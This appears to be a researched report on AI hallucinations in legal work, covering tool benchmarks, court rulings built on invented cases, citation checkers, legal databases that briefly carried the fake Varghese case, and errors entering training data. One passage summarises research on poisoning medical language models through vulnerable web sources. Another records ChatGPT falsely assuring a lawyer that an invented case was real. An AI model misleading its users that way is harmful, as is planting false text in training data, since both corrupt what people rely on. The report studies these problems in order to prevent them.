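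The Vals scores also cannot be compared directly with the Stanford rates. Vals gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with a minor error could still earn two. If 60 per cent of a tool's answers were perfect and the other 40 per cent each contained one small false statement, Vals would score its accuracy at about 87 per cent, while the Stanford scorers would record a hallucination rate of at least 40 per cent. Vals could also give two of three points for sources that included superseded law, which the Stanford scheme would usually treat as misgrounded.

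One Vals question shows how quickly a carefully prepared answer can go out of date. The question was how many states require hospitals to use a uniform application for financial assistance. The reference answer, written as of March 2025, listed three and noted that Colorado's programme would end on 1 July. Vals collected the tools' answers in July. ChatGPT named the two states whose laws were still in force, so its answer was more current than the graders' reference answer.

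A newer study, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), does include the market leaders, though on the narrower task of surveying the statutes of many states. It checked the tools' answers against those compiled by lawyers at the US Department of Labor. Westlaw's tool was right 58 per cent of the time and Lexis+ AI 64 per cent, both below the 70 per cent that an ordinary retrieval system had scored in earlier work. A custom research tool called STARA scored 83 per cent.

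When the researchers checked STARA's apparent mistakes, they found that the government lawyers had missed many relevant provisions and that STARA's true accuracy was 92 per cent. Correcting for those omissions might also raise the commercial tools' scores. Lawyers who relied on the government's compilation would have been misled by its omissions, which AI did not cause.

In November 2026 Vals and a partner, NextLadder Ventures, reported on 23 AI models, but EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) describes a test of help for members of the public with civil legal problems. No outside group seems to have published a broad accuracy test of Lexis+ with Protégé or CoCounsel as a research tool. Magesh and colleagues kept half of their questions private to prevent vendors from training on them, so at least that half could be run again on the current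 products.

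## AI errors in briefs and court orders

The Stanford researchers measured how often research tools gave false answers, but not how lawyers used those answers. In *United States v. Farris* (2026), three Sixth Circuit judges addressed the conduct of a lawyer who had used Westlaw's CoCounsel to draft two briefs and filed them without checking them properly. Judges in Georgia and India issued orders that relied on nonexistent cases, and two U.S. federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors.

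### A brief called "CoCounsel Skill Results"

John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug crimes in Kentucky and was appealing a sentencing increase for his leadership role. His court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, had a staff member upload trial court documents to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to it, and prepared the reply brief the same way.

The judges first became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources Howe cited. Howe had attributed one to the official commentary on the Sentencing Guidelines and the others to the court's own decisions in *Washington* and *Anthony*. The judges looked for similar wording in other legal authorities and found none, so Howe had probably not just misattributed real quotations.

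Howe's briefs also misstated both decisions. His main brief said *Washington* had reversed an increase like the one Farris received, but the court had upheld the increase. The summary of the invented *Arden v. Pell* contains the same mistake, but *Washington* is a real case. In *Anthony*, the court did set the increase aside, but only because of a question about how to count the people involved. Howe quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had conceded that he had.

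Howe admitted that AI had produced the errors and that he had not checked the draft adequately. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, referred him for possible discipline and removed him from the case. It also ordered the clerk to lock his briefs, presumably to stop people from opening them on the docket, the court's public list of filings. Farris had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

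The judges did not trace the errors to a stored headnote or summary. They asked Howe who had written the briefs and how he had checked them, but not which documents CoCounsel had retrieved. A faulty headnote could have produced the false account of *Washington*, but the model could also have misstated a correct opinion, as Westlaw's older tool seems to have done with *Robers*. The invented quotations make a model error more likely, since a summary would not normally present its own wording as a quotation from the court.

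### Two invented cases in a Georgia divorce

The judges in *Farris* caught the errors before ruling on the appeal, but a Georgia trial judge did not catch similar errors before issuing an order. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025) describes how Nimat Shahid asked the trial court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband had not tried hard enough to find her before he gave notice of the case by publication. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appears to exist. The judge relied on two of them in the order denying Shahid's petition.

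Lynch appears to have drafted the order, so the judge may not have copied anything. American trial judges often ask a lawyer for one side to draft an order for them to sign. This saves time, but a lawyer's false citation can become part of the court's order when the judge signs it. The appeals court made no finding about who or what had put the two cases in the order.

On appeal, Shahid pointed out the invented cases. Lynch ignored the point and filed a brief in which 11 of the 15 case citations were invented or irrelevant. He cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay her husband's legal fees. The court imposed a $2,500 penalty on Lynch, the most it could, and sent the case back for a new hearing.

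Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing. Without one, an appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law, which could have led it to uphold the order. Watkins held that Shahid had overcome the presumption because neither case cited in the order existed. If the order had cited real cases but misstated their holdings, the problem would have been less obvious and the presumption probably harder to overcome.

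### Two federal rulings withdrawn

On 30 June 2025, the same day as the Georgia decision, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* lists the errors the company's lawyers found. Neals had cited three decisions as favourable to shareholders, although the judges in those cases had dismissed the claims. He had also attributed quotations to decisions that did not contain them, and had credited CorMedix with two statements that nobody alleged it had made. The lawyers wrote to him on 22 July, and he withdrew the ruling the next day.

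Neals (2025) later explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that an early draft had gone onto the docket before the usual citation checks. In August he issued a corrected ruling, again refusing to dismiss the lawsuit.

Before Neals withdrew the first ruling, shareholders' lawyers had cited it as additional support in a lawsuit against Outlook Therapeutics. They agreed to withdraw the citation after Outlook's lawyers pointed out some of the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025) quotes the letter in which CorMedix's lawyers warned that the same problems had come up in that lawsuit.

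This documented path from a chatbot to a court ruling and then to a filing in a different lawsuit took less than a month. The filing may not count as a full copy of the error, because citing the ruling is not the same as repeating its false quotations. But the next judge could have relied on the ruling if opposing lawyers in two cases had not checked the citations.

In the other ruling, on 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity, equity and inclusion practices in public schools and universities. Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him that the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law and referred to declarations from four people who appeared nowhere in the case. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the order also cited a case that does not exist.

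Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to pull together information from the docket. Like Neals, he said an early draft had gone onto the docket by mistake. He replaced the order after three days.

Both judges removed the flawed text from public view because they did not want anyone, including people without lawyers, to cite it. Removal is a sensible way to prevent further copying, but it makes the errors harder to identify for anyone who has already used the ruling. Mississippi's attorney general asked Wingate to restore the original to the docket, and he refused, though a copy survives as an exhibit to a motion.

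In a letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) complained that the corrected ruling had no "CORRECTED" label and did not mention the earlier one. Neals replied that a footnote on page 10 did. The footnote explains only that the court had issued a preliminary draft by mistake, and does not list the errors. Leaving the withdrawn ruling online with a prominent warning and a list of errors would probably have discouraged citation almost as well as removing it, and would have shown people with copies what to correct.

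The Star Herald reports that a year after the Mississippi order, the state's lawyers pointed to it when they asked a federal appeals court to give the case to a different judge. A lawyer for the plaintiffs replied that Judge Wingate had made his decision before anyone wrote the AI draft.

### Can a decision stand if its precedents are fake?

The Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026) concerns a property dispute in which a trial court appointed a lawyer to record the physical features of the land. The defendants objected to the lawyer's report. In August 2025 the trial court rejected their objections, relying on four judgments that did not exist, including one dated 1071 in the citation as the Supreme Court reproduces it.

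The defendants complained to the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, which recognised that AI had generated the judgments. The High Court added a warning, considered the merits itself and upheld the decision. On 27 February 2026 the Supreme Court declared that a decision based on such judgments "is not an error in the decision making" but misconduct. It told the trial court not to act on the report for the time being.

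It is unclear who introduced the fake judgments. Shrivastava (2026) reported in *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* that a litigant had cited them, but the Supreme Court wrote of the trial court "deploying" them. Verdictum (2026) quotes the High Court as warning trial courts to be careful when using AI tools in judgments, which also suggests that the judge found them. If so, the defendants had no chance to challenge the fake judgments before the ruling.

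In July 2026 the Supreme Court dealt with a second case, an insolvency dispute involving Jammu and Kashmir Bank in which a company law tribunal had relied on invented precedents. The Court set aside the tribunal's order, along with the appeal tribunal's, and gave the first tribunal two weeks to decide the case again. *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (2026) quotes the Court as calling such a ruling "no decision in the eyes of law".

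The High Court's approach has some merit, because the defendants may have been wrong regardless of the precedents, and a new hearing takes everyone time and money. But the court left the fake judgments in an order it had just upheld, and a later lawyer could easily take that as a sign that they were sound. The July ruling avoids this problem, but it means rehearing some cases that will end the same way.

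### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court and tribunal decisions about AI hallucinations. According to Vaquill AI, the list contained 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 from the United States. Of the American cases, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

The list is growing faster. eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reported that the list grew from 149 to 690 cases between June and December 2025, or nearly 90 a month. Since then it has grown by an average of about 150 a month, though some of the recent additions may be older cases that Charlotin found late.

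Wider use of AI is probably the main reason for the increase, but the tools have also not improved steadily. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight successive versions of the free ChatGPT service on 92 legal drafting tasks. About 25 per cent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or matched the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent for GPT-5.1 in late 2025, the newest model tested. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and less famous ones, which take longer to check.

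*AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An error is therefore generally counted only if someone notices it and a judge writes about it. Nobody knows how often that happens, but if, for illustration, people noticed half of all such errors and judges wrote about half of those, the 2,184 known cases would represent more than 8,700. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that it does not systematically track such incidents nationally.

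Judges can also notice an invented case and leave it out of their decision. Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Inconsistent consequences*, reviewed 177 Canadian decisions that flagged AI misuse and found that 60 imposed no consequence, not even a warning. He points out that a busy tribunal may reasonably decide a case on the sound arguments and ignore the rest. Fake citations that the tribunal doesn't mention will not appear in his figures or Charlotin's.

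The counts also overrepresent invented cases, which are easier to catch than misstatements of real ones. Invented cases were the problem in 151 of the 177 Canadian decisions (85 per cent). The lists are therefore a poor guide to how often errors from headnotes and AI summaries reach court.

### Opposing lawyers, clerks and certificates

Opposing lawyers have the strongest reason to look for errors, and they exposed the ones in Georgia, New Jersey and Mississippi, but only after the judges had ruled. In *Kapahi*, the Ontario case with false quotations from real decisions, Myers had also dismissed the motion before the other side raised the problem in its submissions on costs. None of the seven false quotations had the paragraph number that lawyers normally give. The lawyer who filed them denied using AI and blamed carelessness.

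An opponent without a lawyer is less likely to catch anything, and may not have access to a commercial database.

Law clerks and other court staff are supposed to provide a second check. The drafts had not gone through several layers of review that, according to both Neals and Wingate, would normally have caught the errors. The AI text also came from the judges' own staff, so no opposing lawyer saw it before publication. Neals now has a written ban on using generative AI to research or draft rulings. Wingate has a second clerk review every draft, with a Westlaw printout of each cited case attached. This is a good safeguard as long as the clerk reads the opinion itself, not just the headnotes.

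Some courts have also changed their filing rules. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". A lawyer who followed this rule would have caught the invented cases in *Shahid*. It is less clear whether the rule covers the mistake about *Washington*, a real case with a correct reference, because a lawyer who gives the right page but the wrong outcome may still have "accurately cited" the case.

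In American federal courts, signing a filing already counts as a promise that its legal arguments have a proper basis, so a separate certificate is mostly a reminder. Ontario also requires a certificate, but the lawyer in *Kapahi* filed his argument without one. Court staff could at least refuse filings that lack a certificate, since checking for one takes no legal knowledge.

Vaquill reports that the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule for all filings and decided against it. In June 2026 the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on a single firm whose lawyers it had sanctioned. The requirement puts the burden on people who have already made the mistake, but doesn't address future mistakes by other firms.

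### Testing automated citation checkers

Software could check every citation before a judge reads the brief. To test this, Liu and colleagues took 1,000 excerpts from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used AI to write, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 AI-written statements of what cases had held, which they checked by hand. The 1,300 entries contain 4,499 citations, 1,107 of them with an error. The researchers kept 390 entries for the test.

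The five kinds of error were a case that does not exist, a real reference with the wrong case name, a wrong page number, a quotation with a word or two changed, and a false account of what the court decided. The main system let a language model search the web and CourtListener, a free case-law database, taking up to 30 steps per excerpt. Another test used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, with similar tools.

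| Checker | Share of errors found | Share of warnings that were right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67% | 17% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65% | 29% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63% | 76% |

Without search tools, GPT-5 found only 58 per cent of the errors. With search tools, it found 95 per cent of the altered quotations, 83 per cent of the false accounts of decisions and 53 per cent of the wrong page numbers. All but the weakest model found more than 80 per cent of the invented cases and mismatched names.

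The 83 per cent figure is the most relevant to errors that start in a summary or headnote, but it may overstate how well a checker would do on real briefs. Only 42 of the 300 AI-written statements were correct, so a checker that rejected all of them would have been right 86 per cent of the time. In real briefs, most statements about cases are true, and a checker has to find the few that aren't.

False alarms are a serious obstacle. If the 390 test entries had the same mix of citations as the full set, GPT-5 gave about 40 false warnings for every 100 sound citations, and Claude Code gave about six. In a flawless brief with 30 citations, that would mean about twelve false warnings from GPT-5 and two from Claude Code. A law clerk could deal with two, but would soon learn to ignore a program that regularly produced twelve. A few of the warnings counted as false were useful, since the checkers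 found more than ten real typing errors by the original lawyers.

Many false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener, the free database. The test included 132 correct citations that were missing from it. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported 66 per cent of these as errors, while GPT-5 reported 25 per cent because it more often looked elsewhere before deciding. Page numbers were also hard to check because many are available only on Westlaw and Lexis. Access to a complete database would reduce both problems. GPT-5 also ran out of steps in 30 per cent of the test runs, which a higher step limit would help to fix.

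In *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, a blog post about the research, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson suggest that courts could screen documents at or before filing. This would solve the timing problem in *Shahid* and *Kapahi*, where the errors came to light only after a ruling. They add that Canada's free database does not yet allow AI agents to search it, so an open-source checker can't use the collection that makes checking easiest for people.

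A checker also needs to read the opinion itself rather than a summary of it. GPT-5 spent 39 per cent of its steps searching and reading opinions it had already retrieved, which helps explain why it found more of the subtle errors. If a cheaper program compared a brief about *Arden* with the database's summary instead, it would find "reversed" in both places and approve the citation.

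## An invented case inside Westlaw and Lexis

People usually check whether a case exists by looking it up in a database, which only works if the database contains no invented cases. For a few days in June 2023, both Westlaw and Lexis contained *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, a case ChatGPT had invented. A judge had attached its text to a genuine opinion as an example of a fake.

### How the fake reached a judge's opinion

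Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee during a flight. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. In March 2023 Mata's lawyers answered with a filing that cited *Varghese* and several other decisions ChatGPT had made up. When neither Avianca's lawyers nor the court could find the cases, the judge ordered Mata's lawyers to produce copies. They filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written.

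Castel (2023), in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, found that the *Varghese* excerpt looked roughly like an appeal court decision but made little sense. It begins with a claim over one man's death and then turns to another man's complaint about an overbooked flight. Its docket number belongs to a different case. Among the excerpt's citations, Castel listed six to decisions that do not exist as cited and six to real decisions that do not contain the quoted words or support the argument.

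One of the lawyers, Steven Schwartz, had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real. ChatGPT replied that the case existed and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis. An order of 4 May from the Southern District of New York (2023) confirmed that this was false. Seven weeks later, the invented case was, in a sense, briefly available on both databases.

On 22 June Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. He attached the *Varghese* excerpt to his opinion, with a watermark against citing or quoting it as legal authority.

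### What the databases did with the appendix

A librarian at UNC Law Library suspected that the appendix would cause trouble and spent that night refreshing Westlaw and Lexis to see how they would handle it. Both services added the full text of *Varghese* and linked the citations in it.

Neither company seems to have published an explanation, but the mechanism is probably simple. A publisher receives a court's file, converts it to text and runs a program that turns citations into links. The program treats everything in the file as part of the opinion, because nearly everything in an opinion is either the judge's own words or a quotation from a real source. A watermark can warn a human reader, but it has no effect on a program that wasn't designed to look for it.

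The publishers may have made things worse by being thorough. The free text of Castel's opinion on the website Justia has only page headers where the appendices should be, probably because the court's file stores those pages as images. If so, Westlaw and Lexis must have converted the images into searchable text.

The links were arguably more misleading than the text. A link in a legal database normally means that the publisher has found the cited case, so an invented citation with a link looks just like a real one. According to the librarian, these links led to other fake cases. It is unclear what a user saw after clicking, since Castel had attached only *Varghese* and the databases presumably had no text for the others. All six false citations he listed give the volume and page of a real decision, so some links may have opened unrelated cases.

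People can make a similar mistake to the software's. The lawyers who defended Schwartz and his firm against sanctions listed three of the invented cases in their own brief's table of authorities, though they soon noticed and corrected the error.

The librarian emailed contacts at the databases the next morning. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text of *Varghese* with a picture of the fake decision and added disclaimers. Readers could still see what Castel had attached, but they could no longer find it by searching for its wording, and its citations had no links.

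### Notices and missing links

Publishers now have a routine for such cases. Westlaw puts an editor's note near the top of the decision, usually within a day or two of adding the decision to the database. Until about May 2026, the note warned of citations that "are incorrect or do not actually exist". The new version refers to "unverified citations, likely generated by AI tools used by a party or counsel", and says they are "not attributable to the Court".

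The new wording is clearer about who made the mistake, which helps when a judge is quoting a lawyer's brief. But it would be wrong for an order like the one in the Georgia divorce case *Shahid*, where the trial judge relied on two invented cases. The older note would have suited both situations because it did not say who was at fault.

In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a new notice, marked with a pink triangle and a red exclamation mark, that warns of "unverifiable citations that may be invalid." The company also planned to let users jump to the first suspected hallucination and see whether it is an invented citation, an invented case name attached to a real citation, an invented quotation from a real case, or an invented holding attributed to a real case. This would be an improvement, because readers can't tell from a single notice at the top of a long decision which citations to distrust.

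Both services also remove links from the false citations, although this helps less with false quotations. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation (2026), in *In re Snowflake*, rebuked a man without a lawyer for misrepresenting seven decisions, two of which appeared not to exist. Westlaw's copy of the order links to the other five but not to those two. Keeping the five links is reasonable, since a reader needs the real decision to see that the quotation is missing, but it means a link shows only that a case exists. LexisNexis (2025) advises users to trust only linked citations, but also tells them to verify each one before using it.

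### Links to the wrong case

The librarian found that both databases had occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation, so a link doesn't always show that the named case exists.

The same thing happens with ordinary typing errors. Practice Source's *AI & primary materials. Citation errors pointed out by judge* reproduces examples collected by Mary Matuszak, who runs library services for a New York district attorney. In one, a judge cited a decision involving the company Hidrofiltros as "335 F.3d 927", meaning page 927 of volume 335 of the Federal Reporter's third series. The correct volume was 355. Lexis linked the citation to *US v Riley*, which runs from page 919 to 932 of volume 335.

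The software had evidently matched the citation's numbers but not the case name. Such a program would also have accepted *Varghese*, whose citation points to a page in a real decision, *J.D. v. Azar*. Comparing the names before creating a link would catch both errors. Some correct citations would go unlinked, because parties' names change on appeal and lawyers abbreviate them differently, but a missing link does much less harm than a link to the wrong case.

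Lexis's new system is meant to "quarantine" suspected hallucinations so that the software cannot link them to anything. This should work once someone has identified a citation as suspect, but it would not necessarily help with the Hidrofiltros citation, because nobody had reason to think an AI had invented it.

Readers can't treat a missing link as proof of a fake either. Matuszak found that Lexis also left some legitimate cases unlinked because the judge had used Westlaw's numbering system.

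### How many decisions carry a notice

On 5 June 2026 the librarian counted the decisions with a notice on each service. The table compares them with the American cases on Charlotin's list at the start of June.

| | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw | 645 | 152 | 797 |
| Charlotin's list | about 720 | about 340 | 1,058 |

The databases come close to Charlotin's total for federal courts. For state courts, Lexis has about 64 per cent as many decisions as his list and Westlaw about 45 per cent. One likely reason is that many state trial court orders never reach the commercial databases, so the publishers can't label them. But the publishers may also have failed to label some decisions they do carry. Checking this would require comparing the three lists case by case, because the totals alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

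No newer counts for Lexis or Westlaw seem to be public. Charlotin's American total grew by 41 per cent between early June and 10 October. If the notices increased at the same rate, Lexis would have had about 1,250 labelled decisions by 10 October and Westlaw about 1,120. Either estimate could easily be off by a hundred or more.

Outsiders can count the labelled decisions only by searching for the wording of the notice. The librarian discovered that Westlaw had changed its note when a saved search stopped returning results, and the text of Lexis's new notice was not yet searchable in early June. Publishing a list of the labelled decisions would solve this problem and let researchers and other databases check their own copies.

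### One later citation

By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Shepard's and 265 times according to KeyCite. Only one had cited *Varghese*. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) used it as an example of a fabricated case when fining a lawyer $2,500 for an AI-written brief. Neither database links that citation.

No court is known to have relied on *Varghese* as a genuine decision since the databases added it. If *r* counts only copies that treat the case as real, it has so far been zero in court opinions. The citators do not cover every brief, article and website, but this is still a good result for a text that was once in both leading databases.

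Perhaps no judge would have cited *Varghese* even without the clean-up, since Castel had already called its legal analysis "gibberish" and newspapers around the world had covered the story. The publishers also faced an unusually easy version of the problem, because they had to deal with only one document, a court had publicly identified it as false, and a librarian was watching for it. By contrast, the lawyers who cited Judge Neals's faulty ruling in another case before he withdrew it (Techdirt, *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations*, 2025) had no warning that anything was wrong.

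The notices depend on the same kind of warning, since an editor adds a notice because a judge has written that a citation is false. If a judge accepts a false account of a real case, the decision enters the database without a notice, and a working link to the real case appears beside the false account. Elrod observed that AI errors are now often false accounts of real cases.

*Fletcher* also shows how much work it takes to trace such an error. The judges had found 16 invented quotations in the brief and five other serious misstatements, including a claim that an earlier decision had reversed a penalty that it had affirmed. The lawyer, Heather Hersh, blamed inaccurate summaries on free legal websites. The judges read the CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw summaries of every case she had cited and found none of the false quotations or claims. They concluded that she had used AI to write most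 or all of the brief.

This is good evidence that those summaries did not cause the errors in that brief. We can infer little from it about other summaries or briefs, and few courts will have time to repeat the exercise.

### Keeping the record without spreading the fake

A publisher that deletes false citations from an opinion changes a court's words, which are the part of the database that readers most need to trust. Castel worried that fake opinions might tempt someone to defy a real ruling by pretending to doubt its authenticity. Unexplained differences between the court's copy and the publisher's would make that excuse more believable. This is presumably why both Westlaw and Lexis tell readers they have preserved the citations.

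A court can change the text of its judgments in ways that a publisher cannot. In *Luck v Secretary, Services Australia*, Rofe, Hespe and Kennett (2025) considered a woman's request that two judges step aside from her appeal. She cited an earlier case in which Rofe had supposedly refused to step aside. The case does not exist, and the judges suspected that an AI had invented it. They quoted her argument but removed the case's name and citation, explaining that they did not want AI systems with access to their reasons to spread the false information.

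Redaction at the source protects every later copy of the decision, including those on free websites, whereas the picture of *Varghese* protects only readers of the databases that use it. But redaction also means nobody can look up the fake case by name, so if a chatbot gives it to another litigant, the opposing lawyer will not find the Australian judges' warning that way.

The databases kept the name *Varghese* searchable and removed only the invented reasoning from the text, leaving it as a picture. A lawyer who sees the name in a brief and searches for it will find Castel's opinion exposing the case as invented. This seems the better compromise for a case that might turn up again, though a picture is harder for blind lawyers to read, and software that can read images may turn it back into text.

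Castel could probably have avoided the problem without hiding anything, because Mata's lawyers had already filed the fake decision on the public docket in April, as an exhibit. If he had described the decision in his opinion and cited that exhibit, the publishers would have had no appendix to convert.

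## How errors in reference texts reach training data

There is no laboratory technique called "vegetative electron microscopy", but the phrase has appeared in more than 20 scientific papers, and several AI models have reproduced it. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced it to two articles from the 1950s in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*. When the articles were digitised, the software read across the gap between two columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the other. The error is only in the machine-read text, not on the printed pages. Few people look at that text, but search engines and AI developers use it.

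The phrase then seems to have arisen a second time by coincidence. Two Iranian papers used it in 2017 and 2019, probably by mistake for "scanning electron microscopy", a real technique. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* (2025) gives some support for this explanation, reporting that another paper's publisher corrected the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy".

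A Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent papers noticed the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in 2022, after reviewers and editors at several journals had let it through. Elsevier at first defended one paper, saying that its editor had accepted the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but later issued a correction.

### What the researchers showed and what they inferred

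Snoswell and colleagues gave AI models snippets of the original papers and checked how the models continued them. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the earlier models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Newer models may behave differently, but the test is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the phrase from its training text.

OpenAI has not published GPT-3's training data, so the researchers had to infer the source of that text by comparing what is known about the data behind each model. They concluded that the phrase most likely came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, they also used the contrast with older models to estimate when the contamination had happened. The conclusion is plausible, but GPT-3 was also more than a hundred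 times larger than GPT-2, and larger models memorise more rare phrases, so the difference in data may not fully explain the contrast between the models.

It is well supported that the phrase passed from a bad scan into a model, but the idea that AI then spread it to new papers is a reasonable guess. The 2017 and 2019 papers came out before GPT-3. The phrase became more common in the 2020s, as chatbots did, but authors can also copy from one another or repeat the translation mistake. According to Retraction Watch, fraud investigators treat the phrase as a possible sign of a paper mill, a business that produces fake research papers. Nobody has shown that a model put the phrase into any particular paper. Without knowing which papers copied from which source, nobody can estimate *r*, the average number of new copies each copy produces.

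### Licences, downloads and scraping

A developer can get reference text by licensing a database, downloading an open collection, or scraping a website (copying its pages with a program).

A licence can improve accuracy because the contract can require the publisher to send corrections. But publishers don't always want to sell one. Thomson Reuters refused to license Westlaw content to Ross, which then obtained training questions that contractors had based on Westlaw headnotes. A developer that is refused a licence can therefore end up with second-hand versions of the same text and no way to receive corrections.

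Open collections often include reference works. The Pile, a popular training set, contains court opinions, medical papers from PubMed and Wikipedia articles. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classes all three as "stable", because moderation or expert review makes it hard for outsiders to plant false text in them, and Common Crawl as "vulnerable". The distinction makes sense for studying deliberate attacks, but a stable source can still contain honest mistakes. A similar collection of court documents made today could include the Georgia order that relied on invented cases.

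Common Crawl is the main source of scraped text that anyone can use. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes it as a small non-profit with an archive of more than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes) dating back to 2008. One of its engineers emphasised to Baack that the archive is far from a copy of the whole web. Its old pages are useful to historians, but they also preserve errors that publishers have since corrected. If a crawler copies the wrong summary of *Arden v. Pell* and the publisher fixes it the next week, the archived page still has the error, and a developer who uses that crawl years later will train on it.

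### CanLII's suit against Caseway

CanLII forbids bulk downloading, and in November 2024 it sued Caseway, a start-up that sold an AI legal research assistant, for allegedly doing it. No court has tested the allegations in CanLII's *Notice of Civil Claim* (2024). CanLII alleged that on 3 October 2024 it learned of copies of its material, totalling more than 120 gigabytes and 3.5 million records, on an open search server hosted on the same machine as Caseway's product. It also alleged that Caseway secured the server after receiving a demand to delete the material, but did not delete it.

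Caseway's founder, Alistair Vigier, denied taking anything from CanLII. He told LawNext that the company's models used "only the pure text directly from court records" (*Major Canadian Legal Research Service Sues AI Startup*, 2024). He said Caseway's answers linked to CanLII so that users could check the cases. He also said that nobody at the company had "seen or accepted" CanLII's terms of use, according to BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII sues Caseway AI for copyright infringement*.

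The two accounts differ on whether Caseway had any derivative text. CanLII lists keywords, topic labels and summaries among the work it puts into its database, and those summaries have the same headings as its AI-written ones. A full copy of the site would therefore probably have included machine-written text, while a copy of the courts' own files would not. The alleged size doesn't settle the question, because it averages about 34 kilobytes per record, or 5,000 to 6,000 words of plain text, which is a believable length for a decision with or without a summary.

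CanLII and Caseway settled in March 2026. *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI* (So, 2026) reports that the terms are confidential, so the public still doesn't know what Caseway had copied, if anything. It is also unclear whether the alleged copy was for training, because a search server is just as useful for retrieval, which needs no retraining.

CanLII says it has turned down other commercial requests for bulk access and encouraged those companies to get the data from the original sources. It defends its restrictions partly as protection for people named in court cases. If companies do use the original sources, the policy also keeps CanLII's summaries out of their training data, but each company has to collect and clean the decisions itself.

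### Training each model on the last one's output

One wrong phrase in a training set is a different problem from model collapse, the gradual loss of accuracy and variety. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on collapse.

Researchers took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to write another dataset, and continued to a ninth generation.

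Shumailov and colleagues measured the damage by perplexity on real articles. A model with a perplexity of 34 is about as uncertain as someone choosing among 34 equally likely next words, so lower is better. Training on the real articles lowered OPT-125m's perplexity from 115 to 34. Later models trained only on artificial text were 20 to 28 points worse than this. They still predicted the articles better than OPT-125m had before any of this training, so they had learned something from the artificial text.

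The samples look worse than one would expect from the averages. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about revival architecture, and the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Stopping the models from repeating themselves made the results worse, doubling the perplexity.

Rare material tends to disappear first. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 in a legal corpus mentions an obscure exception, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new sentences. The chance that none of them mentions the exception is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the next model trains only on those sentences, neither it nor any model after it can learn the exception, even if every sentence in the new corpus is true.

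The result depended heavily on throwing away the original text. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each generation's training, performance fell only slightly. Their method of generating text may also have sped up the loss, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so left out unusual ones.

### Replacing the old data or adding to it

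Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argued that total replacement of training data is unrealistic, because old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. They trained series of small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. In one version, each model's output replaced the previous training data, and in the other, they added it to all the earlier data.

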